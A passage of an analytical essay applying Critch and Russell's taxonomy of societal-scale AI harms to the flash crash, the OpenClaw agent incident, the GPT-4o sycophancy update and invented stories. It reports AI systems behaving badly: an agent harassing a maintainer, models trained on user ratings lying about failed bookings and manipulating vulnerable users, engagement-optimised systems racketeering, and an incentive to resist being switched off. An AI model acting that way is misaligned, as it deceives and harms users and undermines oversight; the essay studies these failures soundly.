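That September, staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a more specific account. On an afternoon when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster,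 even though few lasting buyers were left. The fall in prices spread to individual shares, and some changed hands for a penny. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard in Chicago halted trading for five seconds. People intervened mostly later, when the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

Type 1 is a reasonable classification given these findings. The fund's program started the heavy selling, but it would have done much less damage without the other firms' algorithms, and no one was in charge of the combination. An analyst who considered the fund primarily accountable would answer yes to the first question and go on to the second. The fund presumably expected no major impact on society, so the case would then be Type 2.

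In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors alleged that on the day of the crash he had tried to mislead other traders about supply by using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

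The conviction doesn't establish that he caused the crash. He admitted to deceiving other traders, and the specific US ban on spoofing became law only after the May 2010 crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the day's trading and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

An investigation can still change a case's type. If prosecutors had proved that Sarao's orders were the main cause, the answer to the first question would have become yes. But he presumably expected to move prices only slightly and briefly, not to disrupt the whole market, so the case would be Type 2 rather than criminal weaponization, despite his fraud conviction.

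A Type 1 label therefore depends partly on how far the investigation has got. It may mean that investigators traced the harm to many contributors and found none in charge, or that they haven't found the person in charge yet. A regulator needs to know which, because continuing the search is worthwhile only in the second case.

### Measuring a share of responsibility

The first question allows only a yes or a no, but contributions to a harm come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure them. An act is critical if the outcome would have been different without it. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became critical. Anyone whose act was a cause of the outcome then has a degree of responsibility of

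1 / (*k* + 1)

and anyone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six voters in the majority is already critical, so *k* is 0 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five voters have to switch sides before any remaining supporter becomes critical, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. For a vote of 1,001 to 0, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives 1/501.

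These degrees are not shares of a total, since the six voters' degrees add up to 6 and the eleven voters' degrees add up to a little less than 2. Courts have other methods for dividing damages among many defendants.

Suppose patients come to harm when at least three of the five rival wellness apps are too agreeable. If exactly three are, each of those three companies has a degree of responsibility of 1. If all five are, two others would have to change before any one company became critical, so each has a degree of 1/3. A company's degree of responsibility can therefore fall without any change to its product, because more of its rivals behave badly. This is uncomfortable, but the measure describes diffused responsibility accurately. It also matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016).

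The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Suppose one shareholder controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote, and both vote for the same motion. If the large shareholder can only cast all her votes together, the small one's vote makes no difference and his degree of responsibility is 0. If she could have split them 500 to 500, his vote would have decided the matter after that one change, so his degree is 1/2. An investigator who compares a dominant AI company with a tiny one could face the same choice of alternatives, which the formula does not settle.

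Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have given what she knows. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The distinction is useful for the flash crash, where a firm could not see what its competitors' algorithms were about to do, so its blame may have been small even if its causal contribution was large.

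### Designing decisions so that somebody is responsible

Organisations sometimes spread responsibility on purpose. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) notes that university administrators often hand unpopular decisions to a committee. Several papers from 2025 examine whether one can design a decision procedure that prevents this.

They use a stricter definition than Chockler and Halpern's. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused if more than one agent meets this condition. There is a responsibility gap if none does.

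*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates diffusion with two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. The paper illustrates a responsibility gap with the clemency procedure in some US states, where a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and the governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is responsible.

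Both patterns would fall under Type 1 of the tree if they occurred with AI on a large enough scale, but the remedies differ. A penalty that deters either factory saves the fish. The Production Web is more like the clemency case, since a company that holds back loses its place to another. Punishing companies one at a time would achieve little, so a regulator would have to restrain many of them together.

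*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies procedures in which agents act in turn and know everything that has happened so far. In one example, the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have saved the bill by signing it, and Congress could have saved it by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

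They prove that two agents can avoid diffusion only if one of them is a "dictator", meaning an agent who can bring about any possible decision regardless of what the other does. With more than two agents, any procedure free of diffusion must be an "elected dictatorship", where earlier steps settle who will decide and that agent then decides alone. For example, an AI company's safety and product teams might choose one named executive, who then decides whether to release a model. Having a dictator is necessary but not sufficient. In the veto example, Congress is a dictator because it can always kill a bill or override a veto, but the procedure still allows diffusion. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* finds that, for the class of procedures it covers, those without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships.

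Naumov and Tao exclude secret ballots, and they mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without a dictator. But on the strict definition, a voter in a large secret ballot can never guarantee a result, so the vote avoids having two responsible people only because no one is responsible.

Changing the order of decisions can sometimes make one person responsible. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a mixed pair in matching colours. If all three choose their costumes separately and no mixed pair matches, no one is responsible. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for any failure. No such ordering helps in the clemency case. Jiang and Naumov also say that many non-degenerate procedures outside the classes examined in earlier work avoid both problems. They consider responsibility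 only for a forbidden outcome, whereas Naumov and Tao consider it for every outcome.

Finding such a procedure may be difficult. With 30 agents who each make one yes-or-no choice, a full table of outcomes has about a billion rows. Jiang and Naumov therefore describe the procedure by a logical formula, and they prove that checking this formula for diffusion or gaps is computationally hard. Checking by hand is feasible for a company's release committee but not for a whole market.

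### Many hands and the OpenClaw agent

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Nguyen and colleagues summarise them as the problem of many hands, people blaming bugs for harm, people shifting blame to a convenient scapegoat, and owners taking the benefits of a system while disclaiming liability for its harms. Most later writers have treated these as obstacles that better standards and audits could remove.

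Nguyen and colleagues think this is too optimistic. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 with a technical background, seven with a legal one and seven with mixed social and technical expertise). They found 20 conditions that can make accountability unachievable, and turned each into a diagnostic question. They also split the problem of many hands into four types: responsibility can spread within an organisation, across a supply chain, or through AI agents that start further agents, and a powerful company can put itself beyond rules that nominally apply to it. Some conditions came up only in the interviews, such as developers never having heard of the standards for their work. The interviews came from a broader project, and their questions were not designed to cover all 20 conditions.

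Several of the 17 conditions that Nguyen and colleagues detected in OpenClaw are versions of the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people contributed to the software, and none of them is its designated owner. Other companies supply the language models, other programmers write plugins, and the licence disclaims liability. When one OpenClaw agent attacked the volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, nobody could identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence of the other three conditions: people deferring to the AI's judgement, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and pressure for profit.

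The total of 17 makes this case look more unusual than it was. Three of the questions are whether the AI system has legal personhood, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand and learn from consequences. The answer to the first two is presumably "no" for any current AI system, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the third as something no engineering can fix. A hospital's diagnostic tool would trigger the same conditions even if a named doctor signed off on every result and a regulator inspected the tool monthly.

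The claim that some arrangements rule out accountability is also narrow, because Nguyen and colleagues accept that new rules, different liability or better incentives would resolve most of the conditions. They describe accountability as conceptually unachievable only where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities, as an AI system does. OpenClaw had a human operator all along, so it was not such a case. Accountability failed because nobody could find that person, and a register of operators might have solved that quickly. The licence does not necessarily settle the matter either, since the maintainer was not the one using the software under it.

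The claim is strongest for an agent that keeps running after its operator has died or lost control of it. Nguyen and colleagues say that even then, the law could hold some human liable regardless of fault. This would compensate the injured person, but nobody would be able to explain the agent's conduct.

The attack hurt one maintainer, so it is too small for Critch and Russell's tree. If ten thousand agents with ten thousand unconnected operators did the same to volunteer maintainers everywhere, and many of them gave up, it could become a societal-scale harm. It would then be Type 1 even if the police identified every operator.

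### Watching the whole system

For harm of this type, Critch and Russell want new norms of behaviour for the agents involved, and regulation that covers algorithms collectively as well as individually. They cite food and drug regulation as a precedent. A little lead in each meal is imperceptible to the person eating it but can damage the mental health of a whole population, so the US Food and Drug Administration tests products and requires shops to keep records. In 2023 the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms. Critch and Russell warn that if only some places adopt strict rules, harmful algorithms may simply run elsewhere, as in the version of the Production Web where the companies move to looser jurisdictions.

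A regulator needs a way to describe algorithms before it can test them. Critch and Russell suggest something like the Unified Modeling Language, which engineers use to draw diagrams of software and the people who work with it. They also suggest that companies report their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money or controlled substances. They cite a proposal that Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, put to a Senate committee in 2023. It would have required reports on clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and on models with more than 100 billion parameters.

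Size thresholds like these would have missed the flash crash, since trading algorithms can do great damage on modest computers. Audits of individual companies have a similar limitation, which Critch and Russell acknowledge. They therefore want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact across the world, and to assess regularly whether people could still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy". They suggest the results could go to the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional body, but don't choose among them. They also think the work would need a new discipline that draws on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

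An institution of this kind would have a duty to watch for dangerous interactions, so someone could be held accountable when it missed one. On Naumov and Tao's definition, though, it would be responsible for a disaster only if it could have prevented the disaster whatever everyone else did, so it would also need the power to stop other people's systems. The Chicago exchange had limited power of this kind in 2010, and used it for five seconds in one market. A body that could do the same to the world's automated companies would be enormously powerful, and Critch and Russell don't say which forum it would answer to.

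## What did the creators expect? Harm bigger or worse than foreseen

If a unified group created the technology, the next two questions in the tree are about what that group expected. The second question, about impact, identifies creators who misjudged the size of an effect (Type 2, bigger than expected), such as a researcher who posts a prototype for a few colleagues and finds ten million strangers using it. The third question, about risk, identifies creators who misjudged the direction of an effect (Type 3, worse than expected), such as a company that sets out to help ten million people sleep but leaves them more anxious.

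*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier report by Critch and David Krueger on how AI might cause human extinction, makes a similar distinction. It calls a technology "prepotent" if it would transform the whole world in a way humans could not stop or reverse. One of its categories covers developers who fail to recognise that their system is or will become prepotent. Another covers developers who recognise this but don't see that humanity could not survive the result. The first mistake makes the second more likely, because a team that underestimates a system's reach bases its safety work on the wrong assumptions. Many Type 2 harms probably also include a mistake about direction, which the tree doesn't record because it stops at the first "no" answer.

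### A leak and a chatbot that became too popular

Critch and Russell tell two stories about Type 2. In "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company wants to detect hate speech automatically. Its researchers train a text generator to produce large amounts of hate speech as test material, and the generator turns out to be quite creative. The detection tool works very well. Then the test material leaks onto the internet, where people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults".

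Everyone at the company knew the text was hateful, but they assumed it would never get out. Either better security or deleting the text once the tool worked would have prevented the harm.

In "The Indulging Advice Bot", the developers deliberately release a bot that helps people talk about stress, so security would not have helped. In a six-month trial, users say they benefit a lot and almost never regret using it, so the developers publish a free offline version. Over half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them, and many start to think about leaving their job or college. The thought would ordinarily pass, but their friends have had the same advice from the same bot, so quitting feels normal and whole groups of friends quit together. Unemployment goes up and public education suffers.

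The trial didn't recruit groups of friends, so it measured how the bot affects someone whose friends don't use it. Running it longer could not have revealed this problem. Multiplying the result by the eventual number of users would also have given the wrong answer, because the advice became more powerful as more people received it.

### Limits on impact

To prevent such cases, Critch and Russell want professional standards that push developers to predict the effects of their products. They also want AI systems that can tell whether an action would have a high impact and avoid having more impact than intended, especially outside the field they were built for. For example, the advice bot's developers might have put employment off limits.

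A system could respect such a limit in two ways. It could use its own model of the world to predict the effect of each possible action before choosing one, which Critch and Russell call model-based control. In model-free control, a trusted outside source measures the impact and reports it to the system, which learns from experience how its actions affect that measurement. The system then doesn't need to understand why the limit exists.

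Either way, somebody has to define impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known definitions. Relative reachability penalises an agent for actions that make it harder to reach other desirable states, so breaking something irreplaceable costs more than moving it. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it is not actually pursuing and penalises actions that change how well it *could* pursue them. In simplified form, the score for an action *a* is

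R(*a*) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on extra goal *i* afterwards, "nothing" means taking no action, and λ sets how heavily impact is penalized. Suppose an action earns 10 points on the task. The agent could score 20 on one extra goal and 30 on another if it does nothing, or 12 and 34 after the action. The changes are 8 and 4, which average 6. With λ at 1, the action scores 10 − 6 = 4 and is worth taking. With λ at 2, it scores 10 − 12 = −2, so doing nothing is better. Gains in ability are penalized as much as losses because an action that changes the agent's prospects for many goals at once has probably changed something people care about.

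The result depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows the right value in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore adjusts λ while the agent is running, using a method that guarantees a limit on how often the agent breaks the rules.

It isn't clear that any of this would have stopped the advice bot. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do afterwards, and telling one user to take a break hardly changes that. Critch and Russell acknowledged in 2023 that people had barely tried impact limits in real settings and had not applied them to language systems. Since then, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents during evaluation, for instance by replacing an agent's real tools with simulated ones so that a risky action does no damage. Such tests can catch a bad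 action before release, but they don't make the agent itself more restrained.

### Behaviour that depends on the number of copies

Critch and Russell's other technical remedy, scope sensitivity, fits the advice bot better. It means that a system should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, as more copies of it run. If a bot persuades one person to spend her lunch break in Central Park, she has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park is horribly crowded. If the park has room for 50,000 of those people, each copy should recommend it only about one time in 20.

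To do this, every copy needs a rough estimate of how many others there are, so the copies have to communicate at least a little. Critch and Russell suggest that human overseers could handle this, for example by capping the size of a trial. The advice bot would be a difficult case, since a copy on an offline laptop can't detect how widely the bot is used.

A head count also leaves out friendships, which caused the harm in the story. Ten users who know each other matter more than a thousand who don't, but a bot could tell the two groups apart only by learning who everyone's friends are, which many users would hate. A bot would also be treating a user unfairly if it talked her out of leaving a job when leaving was her best choice, just because it had already advised 10,000 others to leave. The overseers' cap avoids both problems, but only if somebody checks for effects on groups before raising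 it.

### Training on engagement

The creators in the Type 3 stories expect a large effect and think it will be good. In "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users releases a tool for drafting replies. A new feature privately explains each draft. When Julia invites a user to a party, the helper suggests saying he will be late and notes that he needn't mention his earlier plans with Kevin, because she might be jealous or offended.

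The email helper counts a draft as a success whenever the user sends it. Explanations that make users a little nervous get more drafts sent, because a nervous user feels the helper is getting them through a tricky situation. So the helper learns to give more of these explanations. Over several years, people become anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence. The creators wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as measuring how much they used the product.

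"The Corrupt Mediator" describes the same fault in software whose users are governments. A company sells software that helps neighbouring states negotiate, and trains it to increase engagement. The software settles the small disputes that bother individual officials, while the agreements between their governments become so complicated that no one can manage them without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

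Critch and Russell call this strategy racketeering: a system creates problems that make its users depend on it more. They also warn that a system learning from user feedback could deceive people into thinking it is more helpful than it is. Such a system also has an incentive to stop users from switching it off.

Experiments support the warning about deception. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every setting, but within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behaviors. For example, when a flight booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down.

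Williams and colleagues then tested a therapy setting in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would barely show in average user satisfaction, and the manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved their test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

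The setup probably made the vulnerable users easier to spot than in real life, since their background descriptions implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The conversations were also only one or two turns long, too short for anything like the slow racketeering in the stories. Still, anyone who read the paper in late 2024 knew that training on user ratings could go wrong in this way.

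Whether it *would* go wrong was less clear. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for human well-being, calls sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) a predictable result of rewarding approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed evidence from three large collections of human choices between chatbot responses. In one, made up of votes by real users, the preferred response was more agreeable 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. In another, which researchers had designed to capture diverse values, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The gap also varied with the subject. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters in the first collection preferred agreement by 23 points, while those in the second slightly preferred disagreement.

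Training on human feedback may or may not make a model flatter users, depending on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge, so developers have good reason to test for it.

### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Russell analyse these failures as problems of delegation, in which people hand a task to AI systems. The simplest kind is single/single delegation, where one person relies on one system. One approach they discuss is the assistance game, in which a system must serve a person's preferences without being told what they are, so it has to learn them from her behaviour. Deceiving her would then be a poor strategy, because it would spoil the system's information about what she wants. But the approach can fail if its designers get the details of the game wrong, and in its simplest form it doesn't deal with systems that change the person's preferences.

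In multi/single delegation, many people depend on one system. Even an ordinary product involves at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. The Corrupt Mediator, for example, satisfied the officials who used it at the expense of their countries.

When many people rely on many systems (multi/multi delegation), the systems can undo each other's work. The email helper is arguably an example. Even if each copy were perfectly loyal to its own user, advising that user to be guarded might be good advice if everybody else had become touchy, and following it would make the others touchier still. Unlike in diffused responsibility, one company made every copy, so somebody could have noticed the problem and fixed it.

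*ARCHES* also describes single/multi delegation, in which one person delegates to several systems, and argues that the simple case of one person and one system rarely lasts. Once a powerful system works for one user, its creators want to sell copies, rivals want to build their own, and outsiders want some control over it. The creators may also disagree about how to use it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

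OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that began rolling out on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached completion the next day. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. By Sunday the company could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

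The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The company also says ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

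OpenAI's account is unusually specific about what it knew before the launch:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process, although research on related problems was under way |

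The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

It is doubtful that the update caused harm on a societal scale, since it lasted only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. But these cases involve more than one version of the model, and none shows what this update did. The episode is still a good test of the questions about what the creators expected, because so much of the evidence is public.

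On the second question, OpenAI says it expected "a fairly subtle update". Taken literally, that means the answer is no and the case is Type 2. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used the product every week, and the company plainly expected that product to have a major impact. OpenAI's admission that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice is a somewhat better argument for Type 2. Even so, the mistake that did the damage was about the direction of the impact, since OpenAI took users' approval as a sign that the update was good for them. Type 3 is therefore the better label if the answer to the third question is no.

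That answer is less certain than OpenAI's account suggests. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But the company's account alone suggests that testers felt a vague unease, whereas the employees describe a team that had identified the problem. Neither account shows that anyone expected this one update to pose a substantial risk to society, so Type 3 still seems right for the launch itself.

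OpenAI's conduct is harder to defend after it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. That version was an update from March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. The company kept this version because it was better at maths, science and coding. From then on OpenAI knew about the sycophancy, and victims' lawyers allege that it put engagement before safety, which would be willful indifference. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had said internally that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

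### Whose expectation counts, and when

Some people at OpenAI had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020, staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to let people make chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Colleagues disagreed with her and said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

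If one employee's warning is enough to show that a company expected harm, the answer to the third question will be yes for every large AI company, because someone there will always have predicted harm. Counting only the chief executive's beliefs would let a company protect itself by keeping warnings from the chief executive. *ARCHES* suggests that when developers have no clear consensus, the uncoordinated category may fit better. That seems wrong for OpenAI, which had internal disagreements but a single process for deciding whether to launch.

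A more workable rule is to count any information that reached the people with authority to approve or stop the release, or would have reached them if they had not arranged to avoid it. At OpenAI, the decision-makers had seen the testers' doubts. Krueger's 2020 warning would count only if they still knew of it in 2025.

*ARCHES* also helps settle the date at which to judge the creators' expectations, which Critch and Russell leave open. Its test is what the developers recognised before the technology was *both* deployed and dangerous. If a product is harmless on release and becomes dangerous a year later, the developers' expectations throughout that year count. By this standard, the advice bot's creators should have updated their expectations as the downloads climbed. If a product changes every few weeks, its creators' expectations need to be assessed separately for each release.

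*ARCHES* counts a harm as unexpected even if the team never tried to assess its system. Such a team falls under "unrecognized", along with a team that tried and got it wrong. This accurately describes what the team believed, but it gives developers a reason to avoid testing, because they get a milder label if they find out less.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI itself had published guidelines telling its models to avoid the behaviour. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left the test out to stay ignorant. The company says the relevant research had not yet become part of the launch process, which sounds like ordinary haste. An analyst could therefore keep the Type 2 or Type 3 label for a team that didn't think to look, and treat a team that suspected a problem and chose not to check as having expected it. The tree doesn't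 cover the legal question of foreseeability, which is whether a team *should* have looked.

### Which records settle it

We can rarely tell from the harm alone what anyone expected. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users thought ChatGPT's flattery was a by-product of training, while others were sure the company had chosen it deliberately to keep people hooked. Only the company's internal records could show which of them was right.

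For the second question, the most useful records are probably routine business records, such as user forecasts and orders for computing capacity. A company that rents servers for 50 million people can't claim that it expected a few thousand. For the third question, an analyst would start with pre-launch risk assessments, which list the harms that the creators considered and how likely they thought them. Test records show what the creators learned and which risks they didn't test for. Launch approvals and internal messages show who had seen the results.

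System cards, the public documents in which developers describe their safety testing of a new model, are useful because they are dated and the company can't quietly change its account of what it believed. But they don't cover every update. In 2025 OpenAI published them for big launches, and it admits that its release notes for smaller updates said too little. After the April episode, it promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates too.

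Some developers also publish a description of the behaviour they are aiming for, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast argued that such a document helps outsiders tell whether bad behaviour was intended or a training mistake. It does help show what the developer wanted, which matters for the fourth question, but not necessarily what the developer expected. A company can sincerely want honest answers and still expect its model to flatter users. Anthropic warns that its models might not always live up to the constitution.

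Accounts written after the event deserve the most caution. OpenAI's is detailed and admits mistakes, but the company wrote it a week after the launch, when its reputation was at stake. The employees who spoke to the *Times* may have had their own reasons to remember being right. Messages from the days before the launch would be better evidence than either.

### Can a frontier developer still be surprised by the size of its impact?

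The companies that build the most advanced AI models say openly that they expect enormous effects. In its constitution, Anthropic calls AI possibly one of the most "world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history", and describes its decision to build it anyway as a calculated bet. If statements like this are enough to answer the second and third questions, both answers are yes for everything the company makes. Any harm from its products would be Type 4 or worse, even if an unforeseeable bug caused it. A rival that had not mentioned the dangers would get the milder label for the same bug.

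The third question therefore has to be about a risk specific enough to act on, and "AI might be catastrophic" is too vague. Anthropic also warns in its guidance for its models that products built for engagement can harm people's long-term interests, which is much closer to the harm in the email helper story. If one of its products did this, the company could not claim it had never considered the possibility, but an analyst would still need to know whether anyone expected the harm from that product.

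One could read the second question just as narrowly, as asking whether the creators expected this particular kind of impact. Critch and Russell lean toward this reading when they note that the advice bot's effect on unemployment was very different from the impact its creators had in mind. But on this reading almost every Type 3 harm becomes Type 2. The email helper's creators, for example, didn't expect to affect trust between friends either. The two types stay distinct only if the second question is about the overall size of the impact.

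Read that way, Type 2 can't apply to a frontier developer's main products. It can still apply to things the developer never meant the public to use, such as test data or an internal prototype, and to small teams whose free software becomes wildly popular. Minor updates used to be a plausible exception too, but OpenAI published, as one of its lessons from April 2025, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so it can't easily claim that it expected a later update to have little effect.

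## Harm foreseen and accepted: willful indifference

Harm is Type 4, willful indifference, when a technology's creators expect it to pose a substantial risk to society and go ahead anyway, without intending to hurt anyone. Critch and Russell give pollution, mental illness and misinformation as examples. A factory owner who knows that his waste is killing the fish downstream doesn't want them dead, and would keep them alive if it cost him nothing.

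Critch and Russell also think indifference makes the earlier types of harm more likely. An employee who notices that a product is doing unexpected damage may find it hard to change anything while the company profits from it, unless someone outside the company could expose the problem or step in.

### The audit of X-corp

In A/B testing, a company randomly shows users different versions of a product and keeps the version that scores better on some measure. In Critch and Russell's story "Harmful A/B Testing", a company called X-corp automates this process to expand its user base. The system learns to attract more people by getting users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The tools become more necessary as more people use them, and X-corp earns a lot of money.

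Some X-corp employees complain that the company has no adequate way to check whether its changes benefit users, but the time never seems right to interfere with a profitable strategy. One of them gets a non-profit to audit the company's ethics. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system. No regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that no existing technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp continues to grow and harm its users.

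The auditors were looking for misconduct inside the company, and there may have been little to find. The managers wanted more users and didn't have to order anyone to make them miserable. The harmful part of the strategy existed only as settings in a system that nobody could read. Because the auditors had to prove a fault and X-corp didn't have to prove its product was safe, the company benefited from everyone's ignorance.

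Critch and Russell's technical remedy is interpretability, which means building AI systems whose decisions a company's own staff can understand and explain to outsiders. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models that people can understand from the start, instead of black boxes with explanations added later. In another paper they cite, Lesia Semenova and Rudin argue that such models may perform almost as well. The argument is most convincing for fairly simple prediction problems, and the approach has not yet produced a large language model that an auditor could read through.

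They also want new norms for the whole industry. Companies with many users would keep records of how they affect those users' well-being, and outsiders would continually examine these companies, as they do food and drug companies. Professional codes, regulators, political pressure and laws would make these norms hard to ignore.

The well-being accounts would probably have helped X-corp's auditors more than interpretability. X-corp was already running randomised experiments on its users. If it had asked each group how often they had quarrelled with someone that week, the auditors could have compared the answers without understanding any of the settings. They would have needed to compare whole towns, though, because a user with the harmful version also causes trouble for friends who have the harmless one, so a comparison between friends would show little difference.

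The story may not belong under Type 4. X-corp's employees complained about missing checks, but they didn't report that the product was hurting people, and the managers may never have learned that it was. On a strict reading, the managers expected no substantial risk, which makes the case Type 3. It becomes Type 4 only if an analyst treats people who avoid finding out as if they had known. If the managers fully understood the strategy, "side effect" is too mild a term, because X-corp made its money from the users' problems.

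### Why people accept harm at a distance

Ordinary people in experiments behave rather like X-corp's managers. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), 19 people each chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. Fourteen (74%) chose the even split.

In another version, the person choosing still knew that she would get $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the stranger's payoffs were reversed, in which case the $6 option was better for both of them. She could find out for free by clicking a button. Fourteen of 32 people (44%) didn't click. For 16 of the 32, the payoffs were the same as in the first version, and only six of those 16 (38%) chose the even split. Many people apparently care more about avoiding knowingly unfair choices than about being fair.

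The groups were small, and some people may have skipped the button because they weren't paying attention. But the result has held up fairly well. A 2023 review by Linh Vu and colleagues pooled 22 studies of this kind and found that 40% of people avoided the information.

Delegating a task to a machine seems to offer a similar escape. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature*, ran 13 studies with over 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more money by reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it:

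| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing the data the machine learned from | About half |
| By setting a goal, from maximum accuracy to maximum profit | 12% to 16% |

To cheat, someone who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a two, while someone who set a goal only had to turn a dial towards profit. The researchers also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models. The human agents often refused to cheat outright, even when refusing cost them money, while the models mostly complied. General ethical reminders did little to stop the models, and an explicit ban on this kind of cheating worked best.

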